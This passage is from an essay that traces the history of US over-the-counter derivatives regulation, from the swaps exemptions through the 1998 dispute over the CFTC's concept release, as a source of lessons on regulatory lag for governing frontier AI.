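# Lessons from derivatives regulation for governing frontier AI

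## What derivatives are and what regulatory delay consists of

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate, a bond, a currency or a bushel of wheat. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and investors use them to bet on those changes. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges. Others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private agreements between two parties. In the United States, this private market grew for about two decades before regulators could see it properly or act on it, and major reforms came only after the 2008 financial crisis. That history is relevant to how governments can make effective rules for artificial intelligence, an industry that changes faster than its rules do.

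The AI companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes identify them by revenue, training compute or both. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal threshold, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Developers and outside testers measure that through capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how often it succeeds.

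### Futures and swaps

A future commits two parties to trade a set quantity of something on a set date at a price they agree now. The Chicago Board of Trade listed futures on farm commodities in 1865, according to *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2025), a review from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. Futures of a given type are identical except for the price, so a holder can get out at any time by making the opposite trade. The exchange's clearing house stands between buyer and seller and records who holds what.

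A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange streams of payments, often for years. The parties, usually a company or fund and a large bank (the dealer), negotiate the terms themselves. A borrower whose loan's interest rate resets every 15 March until the loan ends in 2031 can get a swap with exactly those dates, which no exchange is likely to list. The drawback is that each side depends on the other to pay.

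Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million for five years at a floating interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a dealer a fixed 4% a year on $100 million, and the dealer agrees to pay it the floating rate on the same sum. The $100 million is the notional amount, which the parties use to calculate their payments but never exchange. In a year when the floating rate is 5%, the company owes the dealer $4 million and the dealer owes the company $5 million, so the dealer pays the $1 million difference. The company pays $5 million in interest on its loan, so its total cost is $4 million. In a year when the floating rate is 3%, the company pays $3 million in interest and $1 million to the dealer, so its total cost is again $4 million.

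On the day of signing, the swap has a market value of zero: neither side would pay anything to get into it or out of it. Now let rates jump the next day, so that dealers want a fixed 5% on new five-year swaps. The company's old contract saves it $1 million a year, for five years, against a new one. Money due later is worth less than money today, so each year's saving has to be discounted, here at 5%:

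$1m/1.05 + $1m/1.05² + $1m/1.05³ + $1m/1.05⁴ + $1m/1.05⁵ ≈ $4.33m

That is the swap's market value, the price of replacing it. If the dealer went bankrupt that afternoon, the company would lose $4.33 million, not $100 million. Even if rates jumped to 9%, the loss would be only about $19 million. Counterparty risk is the danger that the other side fails while it owes money on a contract. The notional amount of an interest rate swap overstates this risk many times over.

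Netting and margin can reduce this exposure further. If the company owes the same dealer $3 million on a second swap, a netting agreement lets it subtract that debt from what the dealer owes it, leaving $1.33 million at risk. The agreement has to be enforceable in bankruptcy. Otherwise the company might have to pay its $3 million in full and then claim its $4.33 million alongside the other creditors. Margin is cash or securities that a party posts to cover losses. If the dealer has posted $1 million, the company's exposure falls to $0.33 million. Variation margin is adjusted as the contract's value changes, while initial margin is an extra amount held in case prices move again before the surviving party can replace the contract.

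The world totals shrink in the same way. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), puts the notional amount of all OTC derivatives at $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Their gross market value was $22.8 trillion, or 2.7% of the notional amount. Netting reduced the exposure to $3.4 trillion, or 0.4% of the notional amount, before accounting for margin.

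Notional amounts are not always an exaggeration, though. A credit default swap works more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. On a $10 million bond, the fee might be $100,000 a year, and the seller may owe up to the full $10 million. The notional amount here is the potential payout, according to the BIS review. While the borrower looks sound, the contract's market value can stay close to zero, and only the market value appears on the seller's balance sheet. The buyer doesn't need to own the bond. Speculators bought such "naked" protection to bet on a Greek default, until the European Union banned the practice for government debt in late 2012. Because buyers don't have to own the debt, the amount of protection on a borrower isn't limited by how much the borrower owes.

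### Why nobody could see total exposures

A clearing house on a futures exchange records every position, but in the private market only the two parties to a contract necessarily know about it. A bank could examine a dealer's accounts and credit rating before signing, and had good reason to, but it could not examine the dealer's other contracts. If the dealer had sold the same protection to thirty-one banks, each saw one manageable exposure, and no one was responsible for adding them up.

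Some derivatives, including credit default swaps, create payment obligations that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet. The BIS review concludes that, as a result, bank supervisors and statistical agencies largely could not see them. Central banks began to collect some of the missing data through surveys. The first, in 1986, covered turnover in four countries. The survey added interest rate derivatives in 1995, and half-yearly figures on outstanding contracts started only in 1998. Even those figures are totals by type of contract and type of counterparty, so they do not show which firm owes what to which other firm.

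The authorities had little information about the derivatives market, as one estimate of its size shows. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a request for public comment. The document takes a notional total of $28.7 trillion from ISDA's survey of its own members. It multiplies this by "about 3 percent", a ratio from a report by Congress's auditors, to estimate a worldwide market value of over $860 billion. Judging by the 2025 figures, the ratio has held up well, but a regulator cannot work out where the risk lies from a trade association's survey and a rule of thumb.

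### The four delays

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in an industry and an effective rule that addresses it. It consists of delays in noticing the change, getting legal authority to act, writing the rule and putting it into effect. These delays have different causes, so fixing one may not shorten the others.

Noticing a new product requires knowing how large the exposures are and who holds them, as well as knowing that the product exists. Officials knew about swaps in the 1980s but lacked this information about exposures.

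An agency may notice a problem and still have no power to act. The banking economist Edward Kane, in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, gives the example of money market funds. US law once capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and these funds grew by pooling small savers' money and lending it to banks through large certificates of deposit, which the cap no longer covered. Bank regulators may well have wanted to stop their growth. But the funds came under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which fought the bank regulators' attempts to get the necessary authority from Congress, so better data would not have helped them.

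Writing a rule is slow partly by design. In its 1998 document, the CFTC only asked questions, and it allowed two months for replies. Any restriction would have needed a proposal and another round of public comment. The number of rules can add to the delay. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2012) describes regulators still trying to propose and finalise the hundreds of rules required by the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis.

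A finished rule may then take years to cover the risk it is meant to address. The CFTC promised in 1998 that any new restrictions would apply "prospectively only", not to existing contracts. According to ISDA, interest rate derivatives with a notional amount of $148.2 trillion, 22% of the total, had more than five years left to run at the end of 2025. A rule limited to new contracts would leave those derivatives uncovered for at least five years, unless the parties closed them early.

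### Why rules come late

Kane describes regulation as a cycle that never ends. Regulators restrict what firms may do, and firms look for ways around the restriction that comply with its wording, such as relabelling a product or moving it to another country or another kind of company. Kane calls this avoidance, as distinct from evasion, which means breaking the rule. Regulators eventually respond with new rules ("reregulation"), and the firms start again. He named the cycle the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's thesis, antithesis and synthesis. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), Kane argues that avoidance begins at once, while reregulation follows after a long delay and often under the pressure of a crisis.

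Regulators adapt more slowly than firms partly because they have weaker incentives to keep up. *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm* (Kane, 1991) argues that private managers who adapt slowly risk a takeover, whereas officials feel comparable pressure mainly in crises and around elections. Firms with their own money at stake also get better information about new risks than regulators do, and officials may prefer not to publicise trouble at the firms they oversee. A rule that keeps firms out of a market works only while getting round it costs more than the extra profit from being there. Cheaper computing and communications keep lowering that cost, so a rule can stop working without being repealed. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981) adds that when change is faster and less predictable,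 firms respond sooner and regulators later, which widens the gap between them.

Delay also makes an innovation harder for regulators to undo. Kane's 2012 paper describes a network that got around the limit on US deposit insurance by splitting a large deposit into pieces below the limit and spreading them over many banks. One depositor could insure as much as $50 million this way, and over 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane concludes that high volume gives an innovation something like squatter's rights, because authorities hesitate to undo what so many people already use.

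The mechanism is persuasive, but Kane, a critic of bank regulation, chose the cases to illustrate it, and they do not measure how long lags usually last. He also seems undecided about whether several competing regulators do better than one. In his chapter on money market funds, he argues that rivalry makes agencies adapt sooner, but the 1991 paper warns that rivals may compete to be more lenient when they can shift the cost to taxpayers unnoticed.

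The law can also fall behind when no one is trying to avoid it. Writers on technology call this the pacing problem, and it is the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Andrew Askland explains in the introduction that drafters write for a technology as it exists at one moment, and the technology then changes. Marchant adds in his chapter that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, so the gap would have grown even if the rate of invention had stayed constant. In one of his examples, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the ozone standard up to date, but the same statute tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change. This problem is different from the one Kane describes and calls for different remedies.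 Review dates and expedited rule-making may help when a rule is out of date, but they are less obviously an answer to a firm that is redesigning its products to stay outside the rule.

Regulating earlier has its own difficulty, which David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on the existing design.

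Collingridge still thought control was possible. He put little faith in better forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer options that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling find that later writers on responsible innovation take up this advice along with the dilemma, but undervalue Collingridge's other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies a weakness in the advice to prefer options that are easy to correct. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring car exhaust.

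Croy also doubts that the choice is usually so stark. He argues that most technologies are neither wholly unknown nor impossible to change, and that people can predict their effects to some degree. He gives the example of the electric car in 1990, whose consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

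## 1974 to 1997: how swaps came to be exempt from futures law

### Why a swap might have been an illegal future

Before 1974, US futures law covered only the commodities that Congress had listed, such as wheat, corn and livestock. Exchanges had begun to offer futures on precious metals and foreign currencies, and no federal agency regulated these contracts. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the CFTC and extending the Commodity Exchange Act, the main futures statute, to virtually anything on which people might write a futures contract. Futures on the listed commodities already had to trade on a federally approved exchange, and now all futures did. Keeping the trading in one place made fraud and price manipulation easier to police, and the CFTC approved the design of exchange contracts in advance. A future agreed privately was illegal, so neither party could enforce it in court.

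Congress did not define a futures contract, however, so the CFTC and the courts developed a definition. In *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, lists what they looked for: a price fixed at the start, an obligation on both sides to perform, and the use of the contract to shift or take on the risk of price changes. The parties also had to be able to settle either by delivering the commodity or by making an offsetting trade. A future had to be traded on an exchange to be legal, but exchange trading was not part of the definition, so a private contract could be classed as a future and therefore be illegal.

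Two exclusions protected some private contracts from futures law. One covered forwards, in which the parties agree to deliver goods later, as when a farmer sells a crop before the harvest. The other covered dealings in foreign currency and government securities, and the Treasury had asked for it to protect currency trading between banks. Swaps spread after IBM and the World Bank agreed a large currency swap in 1981, as Lockwood (2020) recounts in *From bombs to boons*, a study of how US regulators' views of derivatives changed. Many swaps fitted neither exclusion. An interest rate swap, for example, delivers no goods and need not involve a foreign currency.

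The CFTC could therefore have acted against swap dealers, but the dealers' customers were also a threat. If a company that owed its dealer money persuaded a judge that the swap was an off-exchange future, it would owe nothing, and the ruling would cast doubt on other swaps. Laszlo Tauber, a wealthy currency trader, made this argument to avoid paying for 68 trades. A federal appeals court rejected it in 1993, but on the basis of the exclusion for foreign currency, which did not cover interest rate swaps.

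### From a policy statement to a rule

In July 1989 the CFTC promised not to regulate a cash-settled swap as a future if it met five conditions. The parties had to tailor its terms individually. They could not cancel it with an opposite trade, as holders of futures can. No clearing house or margin system could back it. It had to relate to the parties' line of business, which for a dealer could be dealing itself. Nobody could market it to the general public. The CFTC reasoned that exchange rules did not suit swaps because swaps lacked the features that make exchange trading workable.

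This promise did not bind the courts. In April 1990 a federal court ruled that private contracts for North Sea Brent crude oil were futures. The traders had argued that the contracts were forwards because they gave no right to avoid delivery. The court found that the contracts were highly standardised, and that traders commonly offset one against another and used them mainly to shift or take on price risk. Five months later the CFTC issued a formal interpretation classifying the contracts as forwards, with one commissioner dissenting. Swap dealers had no assurance that the next court would agree with the agency.

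Congress then gave the CFTC a stronger power in the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992. The agency could now exempt a contract from almost all of the futures law, including the exchange requirement, if the exemption was consistent with the public interest and only "appropriate persons" took part. It did not have to decide whether the contract was a future, and an exempt swap would still be legal if a court later ruled that it was one. The CFTC could not waive the restrictions on stock futures, so the legality of swaps based on share prices remained in doubt.

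The CFTC used its new power in January 1993. Its rule, known as Part 35, set five conditions, which the CFTC restated in 1998:

1. The contract had to fit the rule's definition of a swap, which included interest rate, currency and commodity swaps.
2. Both parties had to be "eligible swap participants", such as banks, insurers, companies or individuals with more than $10 million in assets, and government bodies of any size.
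3. The contract could not belong to a class of interchangeable contracts with standardised economic terms, such as amounts, payment dates and maturities.
4. The creditworthiness of any party that might owe money had to be a material consideration.
5. The parties could not make the trade on a "multilateral transaction execution facility", such as an exchange.

The exemption applied retroactively from October 1974, so it also protected existing swaps. The creditworthiness condition ruled out central clearing, because parties that rely on a clearing house need not worry about each other's ability to pay. Unlike the 1989 statement, the rule expressly allowed parties to post margin to each other.

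CFTC officials told GAO that Congress had directed them to exempt swaps as people then traded them. The exemption's conditions matched that market, in which large parties made custom contracts and checked each other's credit. The conditions also limited the exemption, because the CFTC did not want it to permit an unregulated market that worked like an exchange.

### How the assumption wore away

Futures had developed from custom-made grain contracts, and swaps were becoming standardized in the same way. GAO found that by 1997 the simplest "plain vanilla" swaps had become more alike in their maturities and the interest rates they used. Dealers worked from standard documents and published indicative prices. The parties still negotiated each contract privately, so a swap could formally satisfy the rule and differ little from thousands of others.

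This is partly the pacing problem, since the CFTC had written its conditions to fit the market as it was in 1993. Avoidance may also have played a part. Lockwood cites the law professor Frank Partnoy, who argues that ISDA's standard contract was meant to evade federal regulation.

A swap that went through a clearing house fell outside the exemption and might again be an illegal future. A clearing house could have protected swap users against a dealer's failure, although it would also have concentrated risk in one institution. The CFTC was willing to consider clearing proposals, and two futures exchanges were developing depositories to hold swap users' collateral, but in 1997 the swap market still had no clearing house. By late 2000 the CFTC (2000) was proposing to drop the condition against standardised terms and to allow clearing.

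### Growth and warnings

The market grew quickly under the exemption. In mid-1997, the notional amount of interest rate swaps, currency swaps and interest rate options was $28.7 trillion, a figure the CFTC took from ISDA's survey. That was 154% more than at the end of 1994. At the end of 1996 there were 633,316 contracts, 47% more than a year before, with an average notional amount of about $40 million.

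The 3% ratio that the CFTC used to estimate the market value came from GAO's *OTC Derivatives* (1997) and described US firms in March 1995. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) reported that a worldwide survey by central banks for the same date had found a ratio of 4.6%. Using that figure would have raised the CFTC's estimate from $860 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

Officials had been raising concerns for years. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers in 1992, "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is." He struggled to see why so many borrowers wanted to exchange fixed interest rates for floating ones or the reverse, and he suspected some were using swaps for purposes a cautious banker would not approve of.

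GAO gave Congress a more detailed warning in May 1994 in its report *Financial Derivatives* (1994). Charles Bowsher (1994), the head of GAO, summarised it for a House subcommittee in testimony of the same title. Fifteen dealers handled much of the private US market and traded heavily with one another. The sudden failure of one could endanger the others, including federally insured banks, and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. Bank regulators could supervise all the financial activities of a bank and its parent company. The SEC had only limited authority over the affiliates through which securities firms dealt in swaps, and the insurers' affiliates had no federal supervisor. Derivatives volume grew fastest at the least supervised dealers. From 1990 to 1992 it rose by 41% at the banks, 77% at the securities firms and 100% at the insurers, one of which was American International Group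 (AIG).

GAO asked Congress to require federal oversight of every major dealer and asked regulators to build a central record of the dealers' largest exposures. The regulators collected more information but declined to pool it. They said that they already shared data informally when needed and that a useful central record would cost too much.

The losses that made headlines were of a different kind. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, sued Bankers Trust, a New York bank, in 1994 after reporting an after-tax loss of $102 million on complex derivatives the bank had sold it. Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy that December after losing about $1.7 billion. Its treasurer had borrowed heavily to invest, partly in structured notes, which are debt securities whose payments vary by formula. The county's case is more a lesson about poor supervision of a public investor than about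 swaps.

GAO later counted 360 losses by customers of US dealers between 1987 and 1997, totalling more than $11.4 billion. The CFTC cited this count in 1998 as a reason for concern about private derivatives, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it also includes losses on mortgage-backed securities and structured notes. Customers or regulators questioned the dealer's sales practices in 209 cases, and only 18 of those involved OTC derivatives. Bankers Trust was the dealer in nine of the 18. In GAO's survey, 2% of organisations that used plain vanilla derivatives were dissatisfied with their dealers' sales practices. These figures suggest that abuse of customers was uncommon, but they cannot show whether a large dealer's failure would have spread to other firms, which was Bowsher's main worry.

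The Bankers Trust affair also exposed a weakness in the exemption. Part 35 had kept the CFTC's powers against fraud, but they applied only if a swap was a future or a commodity option, and the agency had avoided deciding whether swaps were either. Participants in the swap market urged it not to take any action that implied swaps were futures, because swaps based on share prices might then be void. When the CFTC acted against the bank's securities arm in December 1994, it accused the firm of misleading a client while acting as the client's trading adviser, and announced that the case did not affect the legality of swaps. It also proposed a separate fraud rule for exempt swaps, then dropped it after other regulators and market participants objected that it would suggest the swaps were futures.

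### Voluntary standards in place of new law

Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994 and four more by mid-1996. Some would have made dealers register with the SEC, and others would have barred banks from speculating in derivatives. None had passed by July 1996, when the four newer bills were still in committee, according to GAO.

Meanwhile, the industry was writing its own standards. In 1993 the Group of Thirty, an international body of central bankers, private financiers and academics, published recommended practices for managing derivatives risk. Bowsher reported that firms had improved their controls as a result, but that no regulator could make all the major dealers comply.

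In March 1995 six securities firms, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, agreed to a voluntary oversight system they had worked out with the SEC and the CFTC. Corrigan, by then at Goldman Sachs, chaired the group. Five firms would report to the two agencies every quarter; the sixth, CS First Boston, already answered to the Bank of England. The reports covered revenue, trading volume and each firm's 20 largest credit exposures. Each firm also used its own model to estimate the loss it expected to exceed in only one week out of 100.

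The agreement gave regulators data they had not been receiving, but it had serious gaps. The five reporting firms held about 29% of the derivatives volume of the 15 major dealers at the end of 1995. Banks, which already had supervisors, held most of the rest, but the agreement did not cover the three insurers. The firms identified their trading partners by code. The agencies could ask for names, but a CFTC official told GAO that this might not help much in a crisis, when firms could be hard to reach quickly. Auditors reviewed the risk models but gave no opinion on them, because their profession had no accepted criteria for doing so. The SEC and CFTC still lacked explicit authority to inspect the affiliates routinely or make them hold more capital.

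There is good evidence that the dealers wanted such standards in order to keep public rules away. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995), reported that the six firms hoped to head off action in Congress. American Banker's *Risk Management* described another voluntary code, from securities trade groups, as an attempt to pre-empt regulation. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, welcomed the 1995 agreement and said he had resisted asking for legislation partly because "I would not know precisely what to ask for". GAO eventually closed its recommendation for federal oversight of all major dealers as not implemented, explaining that the group's voluntary action, with no market catastrophe in the meantime, "has replaced the urgency for congressional action". Lockwood likewise argues that private standards helped hold off public ones by signalling that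 the market could govern itself.

It is harder to show that Congress would have acted without the voluntary standards. The six bills of 1994 had failed before the firms signed their agreement, although leading dealers had offered the SEC a voluntary scheme as early as April 1994. Many officials also had other reasons to hold back. Lockwood's main explanation is that regulators came to see derivatives as a way to manage risk and make markets work better. The agencies also told GAO that they did not think it appropriate to dictate dealers' management policies. The voluntary standards probably gave reluctant officials another reason to wait.

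In February 1997, Senators Richard Lugar, Tom Harkin and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have written the existing swaps exemption into statute. The CFTC could still have loosened the exemption, but only Congress could have tightened it. The agency testified against this provision, arguing that it needed to be able to adjust the exemption as the market changed. In 1998 it asked the public whether the exemption still fitted the market.

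## 1998 to 2000: the CFTC's proposal, the moratorium and the law that followed

### The April meeting

On 21 April 1998, before the CFTC put its questions to the public, its chairperson, Brooksley Born, raised them at a White House meeting of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group was made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. In 2014 the Clinton Presidential Library released nine pages of handwritten notes from the meeting. The Project On Government Oversight warns in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* that the note-taker is unknown and that the notes may not give the speakers' exact words.

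Born told the group that the market had changed so much that the CFTC had to go forward. She planned to publish a concept release, a document in which an agency asks questions before deciding whether to propose a rule. Robert Rubin, the Treasury Secretary and a former co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, replied that the financial community was "petrified". He said a release would imply that swaps were futures and cast doubt on trillions of dollars of contracts. If Born went ahead, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the market could move to London. He also recalled that hearings in 1992 had produced a consensus to "avert eyes & let it continue", according to *Top Clinton Aides Blew a Chance to Avert the Financial Crisis* (2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek article about the notes.

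Born asked why an agency's review of its own regulations should cause uncertainty. She was angry that someone had leaked the release, and she protested that Rubin was asking the CFTC not to uphold the law. Rubin answered that he did not disagree with the substance of her effort but wanted a less risky way to do it, and he suggested that the agencies' lawyers meet. His deputy, Lawrence Summers, and Arthur Levitt of the SEC also argued for a different approach. Of the four men, only Greenspan seems to have argued against regulation itself, warning that it could suppress the business.

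### What the concept release asked

The CFTC issued the release on 7 May. It contained 75 questions, 70 of them on ten topics and the last five on whether the industry could regulate itself.

| Topic | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible transactions | 28 | Should the exemption cover standardised swaps? |
| Eligible participants | 4 | Should the list of permitted parties grow or shrink? |
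| Clearing | 8 | Which swaps should a clearing house be able to handle? |
| Trading facilities | 3 | What conditions should a swap trading platform meet? |
| Registration | 4 | What would registering dealers achieve? |
| Capital | 3 | Do dealers need capital requirements? |
| Internal controls | 5 | Who should check that firms follow control standards? |
| Sales practices | 13 | Should dealers have to disclose risks to customers? |
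| Record-keeping | 1 | Who should keep records, and of what? |
| Reporting | 1 | Who should report to the CFTC, and what? |

The release left existing rules and exemptions in force, and the CFTC promised that any new restriction would apply only to future trades. Many of the questions raised the possibility of looser rules. For example, the 1993 exemption prohibited central clearing, and the agency now asked on what terms to allow it. The CFTC also conceded that capital requirements might be unnecessary and expected to defer to other regulators that already had adequate programmes.

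Other questions concerned gaps in the rules. Twelve of the questions on eligible transactions dealt with hybrid instruments, which are securities or deposits whose payments depend partly on commodity prices. CFTC staff had recently reviewed a debt security whose buyer could lose the whole investment if a commodity index fell. It apparently still qualified for exemption, because the rule's formula treated the principal as independent of commodity prices.

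One of the four commissioners, Barbara Pedersen Holum, dissented. She agreed that the exemptions deserved a review but thought the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market. Its questions on registration, capital and sales practices did go well beyond updating the 1993 exemption. Although the release was an open inquiry, its scope gave dealers some reason to expect new obligations.

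### The joint statement and the standstill bill

The other three members of the Working Group objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns", questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction and said that they were prepared to pursue legislation. Greenspan also told CNBC that day that the derivatives market had grown up in a period of unusual prosperity. He said nobody would fully know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested".

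On 5 June the three men sent Congress a draft bill. It would have stopped the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps and hybrid instruments, given some legal protection to derivatives based on company securities, and required the Working Group to report on the market within a year. According to the Treasury Department, the ban would also have covered interpretations and policy statements that restricted exempt swaps. The ban would have lasted until Congress next authorised the CFTC's funding for a year after fiscal 2000.

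In her Senate testimony of 30 July, *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) argued that the bill would do much more than preserve the status quo. She said it would prevent the CFTC from responding to an emergency in the swap market and might force it to abandon fraud investigations, while the SEC and the Treasury's savings-bank regulator would remain free to finish their own derivatives rules. She also produced a March letter to Congress in which Rubin declined a study of dealers' sales practices that GAO had recommended, explaining that the Working Group had no independent budget and that each agency would continue to decide its own role. Three months later he proposed that the same group carry out a broader study while the CFTC took no action.

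A second bill, before the House banking committee, went further. Born testified there on 24 July that it would require the CFTC to get the Treasury Secretary's approval before even proposing action on swaps. It would also create an eight-member body to review derivatives law, with three seats for the Treasury and one for the CFTC.

Under this pressure, the CFTC promised that day not to propose or issue new swap regulations before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. Representative Bob Smith, chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, still introduced a standstill bill, the *Financial Markets Reassurance Act of 1998*, on 6 August.

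Opponents argued that the release might make existing contracts unenforceable, that the CFTC lacked jurisdiction, that trading would move abroad, that professional parties did not need protection, and that other supervisors were already watching the dealers.

### Enforceability

Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, gave the fullest version of the legal argument, at the same hearing as Born. It has four steps:

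1. The CFTC can have broad authority over swaps only if many swaps are futures.
2. A future is illegal off an exchange unless the CFTC exempts it.
3. Under the Shad-Johnson Accord, which divided jurisdiction between the SEC and the CFTC and became law in 1982, the CFTC cannot exempt futures on securities that must be registered with the SEC, such as company shares.
4. If the CFTC has broad authority, swaps on shares, and some swaps on credit risk and emerging-market securities, may be illegal. A party that owes money on one could then refuse to pay.

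The danger was real, but it predated the release, because the 1992 law on exemptions had left the legal status of share-based swaps in doubt. It is hard to see how the release made matters worse. The CFTC had set conditions for swaps in 1993 without deciding whether they were futures, and it was now asking whether to change those conditions. Asking this no more implied that swaps were futures than setting the conditions had. Summers answered that the market depended on a "fragile consensus" not to press the issue of whether swaps were futures, and that considering significant new requirements did press it.

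Born replied that the release explicitly said it did not change the status of any contract. She thought neglect created more legal uncertainty than the release did. Some swaps had become so standardised that they might no longer meet the 1993 conditions. They were at risk whether or not the CFTC asked about them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the market had been disrupted since May. Summers told the senators that dealers were reportedly withdrawing from custom contracts for large farm businesses, that some companies were delaying derivatives on their own shares, and that a software firm had chosen to serve the market from Britain. He named none of these firms and called the evidence anecdotal. Born said that her staff had monitored the market and found no disruption. Officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve had been unable to cite any to the House banking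 committee the week before. Born's agency had an interest in finding no disruption, but the burden of proof lay with those who wanted emergency legislation.

Sarah Rosen, a senior adviser on the White House's National Economic Council, also criticized the Treasury's argument. In an email that the Project On Government Oversight later published, she commented on testimony the Treasury had prepared about the CFTC. By the Treasury's reasoning, she wrote, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market", because the discussion might chill that market. She added that, without a better justification, the Treasury sounded as if it wanted to protect traders from regulation.

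Summers's partial answer to Rosen's objection was that, although the CFTC had reviewed many of its other rules without unsettling anyone, this release touched on a question that determined whether some contracts were legal. That defence works for share-based swaps. But Summers also said that the release created uncertainty for swaps that the CFTC could clearly exempt, just by raising the possibility of more regulation, and Rosen's objection refutes that claim.

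Levitt still believed in 2014 that the inquiry would have destabilised the market, but he told Bloomberg Businessweek that regulating new derivatives while leaving old ones alone "would have been the right thing to do". The CFTC had promised in 1998 to leave old contracts alone.

### Jurisdiction

The joint statement only questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction. The SEC (1998) was firmer, telling Congress on 10 June that traditional swaps were not futures and that Congress had given the CFTC power in 1992 to exempt swaps but not to regulate them. The SEC argued that an exemption with a long list of conditions would in effect be a regulatory scheme.

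Born pointed to the statute, which lets the CFTC grant exemptions "either unconditionally or on stated terms or conditions". The lawmakers who wrote it had said they wanted the agency to be able to respond to future developments. She also quoted the Working Group's own advice to Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions for OTC derivatives and impose further conditions if they proved necessary. Greenspan and Levitt were already members of the group at the time.

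Born had the better argument on the power to set conditions. Whether swaps were futures at all was unsettled, partly because the CFTC had avoided the question for a decade. A year later, a White House economist conceded in a memo to the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers that it was unclear whether futures law applied to the market (Williams, 1999, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*).

The claim that the CFTC had no jurisdiction over swaps was also hard to reconcile with the claim that its release threatened their enforceability. If swaps were plainly not futures, no court could void them as illegal futures, and the release was harmless. Contracts might be at risk only if their status was unclear, and in that case the CFTC might also have jurisdiction.

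Rivalry between the agencies probably played some part. Born told the Senate that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had testified in June that Congress should divide the CFTC's authority over the market among them. The SEC denied that its objections were about territory, but it had proposed its own rules for derivatives dealers the previous December. Born noted that these would cover all of a participating dealer's derivatives, although GAO had found that the SEC's jurisdiction reached only about 1.4% of the instruments in the market. The SEC's rules were voluntary, and the agency presented them as a way to reduce the burden on firms.

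### Trading abroad

Summers told the Senate that, according to market participants, derivatives business was beginning to leave the United States. He cited the Eurodollar market, which grew up in the 1960s, as an example of how small differences in national regulation could have large and lasting effects. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (1998), which supervises national banks, also warned that changing the rules might drive transactions abroad.

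The risk of swaps business moving elsewhere was credible in general, because swaps are easy to relocate and Kane describes relocation as one tactic for avoiding a rule. But nobody produced figures on business lost since May, and Born called the claims unsupported.

In the best-documented examples, the threat to American business came from old restrictions that the CFTC was offering to reconsider. Greenspan, in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (1998), his testimony to the House banking committee, said that the London Clearing House planned to start clearing interest rate swaps in 1999. An electronic brokerage was preparing to handle a related contract but might not offer the service in the United States because it feared that futures law would apply. The London Clearing House had already asked the CFTC for permission to clear swaps, and Born warned that the standstill bill might prevent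 the agency from granting such requests.

### Professional parties

Greenspan argued that futures law had two purposes, to prevent price manipulation and to protect small investors, and that neither applied to private financial derivatives. Traders can't corner dollars or government bonds the way they can corner a wheat harvest, whose supply is limited. The parties to swaps were professionals who checked each other's credit, demanded collateral and generally insisted on dealers rated A or better. A dealer that cheated customers would lose its reputation and then its business.

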